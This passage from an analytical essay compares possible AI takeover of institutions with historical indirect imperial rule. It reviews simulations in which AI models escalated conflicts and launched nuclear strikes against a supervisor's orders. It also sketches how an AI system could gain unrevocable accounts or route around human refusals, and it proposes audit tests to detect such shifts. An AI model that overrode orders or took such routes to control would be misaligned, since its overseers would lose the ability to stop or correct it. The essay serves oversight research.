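Fujimoto and Benz also review simulations in which AI models played national leaders. In one study, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study, newer models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These results are a good reason to keep such models away from real weapons. They are weaker evidence about takeover, because the researchers gave the models their authority at the start, and many of the models are now several generations old.

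In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would oversee public contracts. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so legal authority stayed with a person. A government title is therefore weak evidence that an AI system has control. Software that ranks targets for an army may have much more influence without any title.

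AI companies might come to depend less on people before governments do, because they can use their own systems to develop the next ones. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's safety policy lists the ability to do AI research autonomously among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. The share of a laboratory's code or research that AI produces is a useful measure of how much work has moved from people to machines, but not of who makes the decisions. Engineers who write very little code may still be able to stop any change they dislike, but they lose much of that power if there is too much to read and they approve whatever arrives. The share of work done by AI could be the same in both cases.

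### What direct control would cost

Empires ruled through local people largely because they had too few of their own. A company that relied on AI would not have this difficulty, because it could run more copies of the same system. Colonial officials took years to learn the local language and tax records, while each copy could speak the language and read every record from its first day. Copies might also follow instructions more consistently than colonial governors did. But identical copies would share the same faults, so a single error or successful attack could affect all of them.

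Taking direct control could also make some things harder for an AI system. In most countries it cannot own property or hold a bank account in its own name, so it has to act through a person or company that a court can punish. Somebody also has to guard buildings, repair power lines and arrest people who ignore court orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and weapons to reduce this dependence on human enforcers and make protest less effective. Until that happens, anyone who tries to govern without human cooperation risks an uprising like the one in Awadh in 1857.

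Rivals are another obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can already sabotage each other's AI projects, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They think this could deter any one state from trying to dominate the rest. Rivalry deterred annexation in China in much the same way. But this kind of deterrence needs a visible project to threaten. If many countries slowly came to depend on similar systems, there might be no single target and no obvious moment to act, and a government would hesitate to damage systems it also used.

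The owner of an AI system might also never take the last step to formal rule. British officials largely ran Egypt from 1882 to 1914 but left it formally an Ottoman province, because sovereignty would have added little to their control. If ministers routinely signed whatever an AI system drafted, its owner would gain even less by abolishing the ministry, and would become openly responsible for the results. People who waited for a formal transfer of power might therefore miss the change. But a company that feared losing its position at the next election might seek permanent legal rights, much as the planters in Hawaii came to see the advantages of annexation.

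All of this assumes that a single agent is weighing influence through human institutions against direct control. If there is no such agent, each firm and ministry decides only whether to automate its own work. Those decisions may still add up to a loss of human control that nobody chose, even if each is sensible on its own.

### Signs of a shift

Historians can date the changes in Egypt and China from recorded events, such as a dismissal, a new bank account or a regiment's refusal to leave Cairo. Records of similar events could show whether an institution still controls the AI it uses. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole societies, including AI's share of national output (counted separately from labour and capital), the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision.

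The imperial cases suggest narrower tests for individual institutions. The answers could also help show which candidate, if any, is taking the metropole's place. The tests in the table are inferred from those cases and are not established measures.

| Question | An AI system with its own aims | A company or state acting through AI | No single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the system? | Neither its users nor its developer | The developer or a government, but not the institution that uses it | Each institution can, but only at a cost it cannot bear |
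| Who holds the money and access? | The system has accounts or passwords that its owners cannot revoke | The supplier | Many separate systems from different suppliers |
| Does a human refusal stop the action? | The system finds another way to carry it out | The company or government overrides it | A competitor does the work instead |

A legal right to dismiss an AI system means little if the institution cannot work without it. China could dismiss Aglen in 1927 partly because a successor was ready and the customs service kept running. A ministry could test whether it depends on its AI system by working without it for a week, or by moving the work to a different supplier.

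Control of money can change while an institution otherwise looks the same. When the Chinese customs service began to hold the revenue in 1911, it kept its name, its staff and its place in the Chinese government. An AI system might gain similar control simply by receiving permission to make payments without a second signature, so auditors should record who grants such permissions and who can cancel them.

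If officials almost never reject an AI system's advice, the advice may be very good, or the officials may have stopped reading it. Checking whether the action stopped when someone did refuse is more informative than counting refusals.

Officials also need to know when to refuse. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. If one AI system both gives the advice and reports on the results, its users may keep the right to intervene without learning that they should. British ministers had a similar problem with Colvin's reports from Egypt.
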